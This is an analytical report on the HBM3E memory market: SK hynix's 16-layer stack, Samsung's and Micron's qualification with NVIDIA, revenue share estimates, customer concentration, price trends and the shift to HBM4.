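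Hybrid bonding is expensive, and a rule change for HBM4 made it less urgent. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, allowed HBM4 packages to be 775 micrometres tall, which TechPowerUp, citing ZDNet, described as enough for 16 layers with existing bonding methods. SK hynix's 16-layer HBM3E, which the company used as practice for HBM4, had to fit into about 50 micrometres less height.

Hybrid bonding, the backup, does not appear to have been ready in time to replace MR-MUF in HBM3E. Zafar reported in *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack* (2026) that the company had verified a hybrid-bonded stack of 12 chips and improved its yield, but would not disclose the yield figure. At Hot Chips that August, SK hynix presented hybrid bonding as a route to stacks of 20 or more layers.

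### What became of the 16-layer stack

At first SK hynix seemed to be preparing to mass-produce the 16-layer stack. Within weeks of the announcement, TweakTown's *SK hynix preps 16-Hi HBM3E memory mass production in 2025* reported that the company was installing equipment and running production tests, with supply expected in the first half of 2025. SK hynix displayed the stack at the CES trade show in January 2025 (Kim, 2025). Wccftech covered a later display and wrote that the memory was said to be going into NVIDIA's GB300. That cannot be correct, because NVIDIA's specifications show that the GB300's Blackwell Ultra chips use 12-layer stacks.

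SK hynix's plans for 16 layers were already shifting to HBM4. On its January 23, 2025 earnings call, the company said it would make 16-layer HBM4 to customers' requirements and expected to ship it in the second half of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily. A year later, SK hynix's 48 GB exhibit at CES was a 16-layer HBM4 stack. TrendForce reported that the HBM3E the company planned to show there was the 12-layer, 36 GB version.

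Nobody had yet commercialised 16-layer HBM of any generation, according to an ETNews report that TweakTown relayed in late 2025. The report also said that NVIDIA had asked SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to deliver such memory by the fourth quarter of 2026. SK hynix was therefore probably not selling 16-layer HBM3E in volume, or suppliers and reporters would hardly have treated NVIDIA's request as an industry first.

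SK hynix's July 2026 prospectus for its US share offering gives some support to the same conclusion. The company names the 8-layer and 12-layer versions of HBM3E as its representative HBM products, but not the 16-layer version. However, it also omits HBM4, although a June 2026 company announcement carried by DIGITIMES refers to SK hynix's experience of mass-producing and supplying HBM4. The list is therefore incomplete, and it does not prove that the 16-layer version never sold.

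Together with the ETNews report and the change of exhibits at CES, this makes volume sales very unlikely. SK hynix may still have delivered samples or small batches, and it has not announced a cancellation in any of these documents.

Cost may have been as much of a problem for the 16-layer stack as timing was. At the illustrative yields of 72% and 64%, 1,000 DRAM chips would make 60 good 12-layer stacks (2,160 GB in total) or 40 good 16-layer stacks (1,920 GB). SK hynix had almost sold out its 2025 HBM capacity by May 2024, so every 16-layer stack would have used chips that it could already sell in shorter stacks. By June 2026 it could also reach 48 GB with 12 layers in HBM4E, the extended version of HBM4, by using chips that hold 4 GB each.

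## Samsung, Micron and the division of NVIDIA's orders

SK hynix had two rivals for NVIDIA's HBM3E orders, Micron and Samsung. NVIDIA had to test and approve each company's stacks before buying them in volume, a process called qualification. It qualifies each product separately, so approval of an 8-layer stack does not cover the 12-layer one. Micron qualified early, while Samsung, the larger memory maker, took much longer.

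### Micron and the claim to be first

Micron announced volume production of HBM3E on February 26, 2024, three weeks before SK hynix. In July 2023, a month before SK hynix announced its HBM3E, Micron was offering customers samples of a 24 GB, 8-layer stack, which it then called HBM3 Gen2. Micron told investors in March 2024 that it had booked its first HBM3E revenue in the quarter ending February 29. SK hynix began deliveries in late March.

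SK hynix says in its 2026 prospectus that it was the first company to mass-produce HBM3E. Both it and Micron can defend a claim to have been first, because "mass production" has no agreed threshold. A company can date production from the first wafers, the first finished stacks or the first large delivery, which may be months apart. Micron's revenue is good evidence that it sold HBM3E first, although one small shipment would have been enough to generate that revenue. SK hynix has the better claim if "mass" refers to quantity, since by mid-2025 it was selling about three times as much HBM as Micron by value.

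On February 27, 2024, Samsung said it had developed the first 12-layer HBM3E stack. SK hynix began mass production of its own 12-layer stack seven months later, when NVIDIA had not yet approved Samsung's.

### Samsung's long qualification

On May 24, 2024, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E had not passed NVIDIA's tests because of heat and power consumption, citing people briefed on the matter. The HBM3E failures, which Samsung learned of in April, covered both the 8-layer and 12-layer stacks. Samsung denied that heat and power were to blame and said testing with its partners was going smoothly. In early June, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that Samsung had failed but said the engineering work was not finished.

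Reports give two dates for NVIDIA's approval of Samsung's 8-layer stack. Reuters' sources said in August 2024 that it had passed NVIDIA's tests, but Samsung replied that testing was still under way. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that NVIDIA had approved the stack in December, for less powerful processors intended for China. December is the more convincing date for the start of supply, because Samsung said in October 2024 that its HBM3E business with a major customer was running late. The August report may describe a technical test that came before commercial approval.

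NVIDIA approved Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E stack in September 2025, according to South Korean press reports, about 19 months after Samsung announced it. An analyst quoted by the Financial Times that month still described Samsung's HBM3E as unapproved for NVIDIA's most advanced processors, so the approval was either very recent or limited. Samsung did not explicitly confirm the approval, but at the end of October it told investors that it was selling HBM3E to all the customers concerned.

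Samsung's bonding method cannot fully explain the delay, because Micron used the same film method, TC-NCF, and its stacks passed. The design of Samsung's DRAM chip may also have been a cause. Huang said in January 2025 that Samsung needed a new design, which suggests that better assembly alone would not have fixed the problem.

Because customers order HBM far in advance, the delay set Samsung back by more than the months it missed. By September 2025, SK hynix and Micron had spent months supplying 12-layer stacks for Blackwell Ultra, and NVIDIA was already preparing to move to HBM4.

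### Shares of HBM revenue

A supplier's "HBM market share" can mean its share of all HBM revenue, of HBM3E sales or of NVIDIA's orders. Research firms regularly publish only the first of these. The table combines estimates by the research firm Counterpoint from The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) and, for the earlier quarters, from *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24.

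| Share of all HBM revenue | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% (remainder) |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. IDC, another research firm, estimates SK hynix's share at 56.4% for the first quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint's 58%.

Samsung's share rose to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, then slipped to 22% and 21% over the next two quarters. NVIDIA's reported approval of the 12-layer stack came near the end of that third quarter, so it probably did not cause the rise. Samsung also had other buyers, including NVIDIA's competitor AMD, which was already using Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E in the MI350 series in mid-2025. The lack of a visible gain in the six months after the approval is what one would expect if NVIDIA had already placed most of its orders with other suppliers.

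Samsung's share rose by 12 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had been shipping HBM4 to its largest customer since February, according to 박, but Counterpoint also found that most of the industry's HBM revenue still came from HBM3E. The increase could therefore reflect HBM4, late HBM3E orders or both.

### Why the HBM3E share may be higher

SK hynix's share of HBM3E alone was probably higher than its 50% share of all HBM in that quarter. The South Korean outlet The Bell reported that the company began mass-production shipments of HBM4 to NVIDIA only at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). If so, almost all of its HBM revenue for the quarter must have come from HBM3E and older types, while some of Samsung's came from HBM4.

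Suppose, for illustration, that HBM4 made up 20% of the industry's HBM revenue, that SK hynix sold none of it and that sales of older types were negligible. SK hynix's share of HBM3E revenue would then be 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. If HBM4 made up 10%, it would be about 56%. Some of the decline in the published figure may therefore come from SK hynix's late start in HBM4 rather than from lost HBM3E customers.

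### NVIDIA's orders

Neither NVIDIA nor its suppliers publish how NVIDIA divides its HBM orders. Each supplier's share of total HBM revenue is a poor substitute, because it includes memory for AMD and for cloud companies' own AI chips. In the second quarter of 2025, Samsung was selling HBM3E to other customers, but NVIDIA had approved only its 8-layer stack, for use in less powerful processors. Samsung's share of NVIDIA's orders was therefore probably below 15%, and SK hynix's probably above 64%.

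Outside estimates of how NVIDIA divides its orders tend to be forecasts. Around the start of 2026, the Swiss bank UBS expected SK hynix to supply about 70% of the HBM4 for NVIDIA's Rubin processors that year. The estimate does not apply to the H200 or Blackwell, which use HBM3E, and UBS made it before SK hynix's HBM4 was delayed.

### What one customer paid SK hynix

SK hynix must disclose any customer that provides more than 10% of its revenue, but does not have to name the customer. The figures below come from note 4 of its annual and interim accounts.

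| Period | Largest customer (trillion won) | Total revenue (trillion won) | Customer's part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no customer above 3.3 | 32.8 | no customer above 10% |
| 2024 | 10.9 | 66.2 | 16.5% |
| 2025 | 23.3 | 97.1 | 23.9% |
| Q1 2025 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 27.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 7.8 | 52.6 | 14.8% |

A second customer provided another 12.4%, or 6.5 trillion won, in the first quarter of 2026.

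SK hynix's largest customer is very likely NVIDIA, though this is an inference. No customer reached 10% of revenue in 2023, and the big increases came in the two years when SK hynix was supplying HBM3E for NVIDIA's processors. The largest customer accounted for 40% of SK hynix's revenue growth in 2025.

Even if it is right, the percentages measure how much SK hynix depended on NVIDIA, not how much of NVIDIA's memory came from SK hynix. SK hynix's share of the orders would be its HBM sales to NVIDIA divided by NVIDIA's total spending on HBM. The percentages in the accounts are instead all sales to the customer, including any conventional DRAM, divided by SK hynix's revenue from all products.

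In the first quarter of 2026, "Customer A" accounted for 14.8% of SK hynix's revenue, down from 27.1% a year earlier. If it is the same company in both periods, its spending rose 63%. Its share fell because SK hynix's total revenue tripled, mainly due to higher prices for other memory.

Estimating SK hynix's share of NVIDIA's orders requires a figure for NVIDIA's total HBM spending. At the average exchange rate for 2025, 23.3 trillion won was about $16.4 billion. If the customer was NVIDIA and all of the money paid for HBM, SK hynix had 91% of NVIDIA's orders if NVIDIA spent $18 billion on HBM that year, and 65% if it spent $25 billion. NVIDIA's spending could not have exceeded total HBM sales, which Gartner, in an estimate SK hynix also cites, put at $33 billion for 2025, so the share would be at least 50%. It could be lower if part of the money paid for other memory, and NVIDIA does buy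 conventional DRAM for its general-purpose processors.

SK hynix warns investors that its key customers can reduce, delay or cancel orders at any time. It normally agrees quantities and prices with them at the time of purchase.

### Falling HBM3E prices

HBM prices became less favorable to SK hynix in 2026. According to 凤凰网's *存储“三国杀”变局* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's August figures, HBM prices were lower in the second quarter than a year earlier. Counterpoint attributed the drop in the average price to price cuts on existing HBM3E and delays in mass-producing HBM4, which would have sold for more.

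SK hynix's prospectus, dated a month earlier, is more favourable. It cites Gartner as saying that HBM prices grew at double-digit annual rates throughout 2024 and 2025, and adds that the trend should continue for several quarters. Gartner's account does not conflict with Counterpoint's, because prices can rise for two years and then fall. SK hynix and Counterpoint disagree about 2026, and Counterpoint has the stronger evidence because it was estimating a quarter that had ended, while SK hynix was passing on a forecast in a document meant to sell shares.

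Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, said the price drop hurt SK hynix more than its competitors because HBM made up more of its shipments and revenue. SK hynix had also signed long-term supply agreements earlier than its competitors. These set upper and lower price limits, so it gained less when conventional DRAM prices rose. Its share of all DRAM revenue fell from 39% to 26% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

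The relative revenue per wafer changed as well. If HBM prices stayed level while conventional DRAM prices nearly tripled, as Gartner had forecast, HBM would go from more than five times the price of conventional DRAM per gigabyte to about 1.7 times. Because HBM needs more wafer area per gigabyte, a wafer of it would bring in a little over half as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM. This estimate is rough and probably somewhat low, since conventional DRAM was cheaper in spring 2025 than over the year as a whole, but HBM's higher price would still no longer make up for the extra wafer area.

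Prices were rising again by late 2026. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices will rise by 10–15% for conventional DRAM and by 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. The overall average can rise faster than conventional DRAM prices only if HBM prices rise faster still or HBM makes up more of the sales. *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录* (第一财经, 2026) reports a similar view from Counterpoint, which links the increase to the new generation of HBM. Neither forecast implies that HBM3E recovered its earlier price.

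### The move to HBM4

Samsung was the last of the three suppliers to win approval for HBM3E, but NVIDIA's move to HBM4 gave it a second chance. Samsung used a newer DRAM manufacturing process for HBM4, while its competitors kept the one they had used for HBM3E, and it made the base die in its own 4-nanometre factory. It started commercial deliveries in February 2026, more than four months before SK hynix reportedly began volume shipments to NVIDIA.

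This time, SK hynix had problems with qualification. TrendForce reported in June that the company had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). That delayed the customer's approval and pushed full mass production into the third quarter. SK hynix moved some of the idle capacity to conventional DRAM, which was by then the better use of wafers anyway. NVIDIA also changed Rubin's production schedule, so the timing of HBM4 sales depended on NVIDIA as well as the memory makers.

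In the same month SK hynix announced a technology partnership with NVIDIA. It covers memory for Rubin systems, NVIDIA's general-purpose processors, personal computers and robots, and SK hynix plans to use NVIDIA's software to design chips and simulate its factories. The agreement includes memory supply, but the prospectus gives no quantities, prices or promise of exclusivity. The partnership is evidence that NVIDIA wanted to keep SK hynix as a supplier, but investors can learn little from it about the size of NVIDIA's future orders.

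Estimates differ on whether Samsung has already overtaken SK hynix. The American research firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung, up 33% from the previous quarter, and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, up 11%. It used South Korean export statistics, assigning exports from South Chungcheong province to Samsung and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi to SK hynix.

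Bernstein's growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix, a lead of only 5%. Counterpoint's estimates for the same quarter put SK hynix ahead by about 50%. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would still leave SK hynix about 25% ahead in the third quarter. The reported overtaking therefore depends mostly on Bernstein's lower starting point for SK hynix. Export statistics are also an indirect measure of revenue. SK hynix's exports nearly doubled between August and September, so a shift of a few weeks between shipping and booking a sale could change which company ranks first.

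Both sets of estimates show Samsung growing faster, and forecasters expect that to continue. Counterpoint's Hwang said in November that SK hynix had held the advantage in HBM3E but customers had responded well to Samsung's HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. UBS expects a near tie that year, with Samsung at 41% of shipments and SK hynix at 39%, measured in bits rather than revenue.
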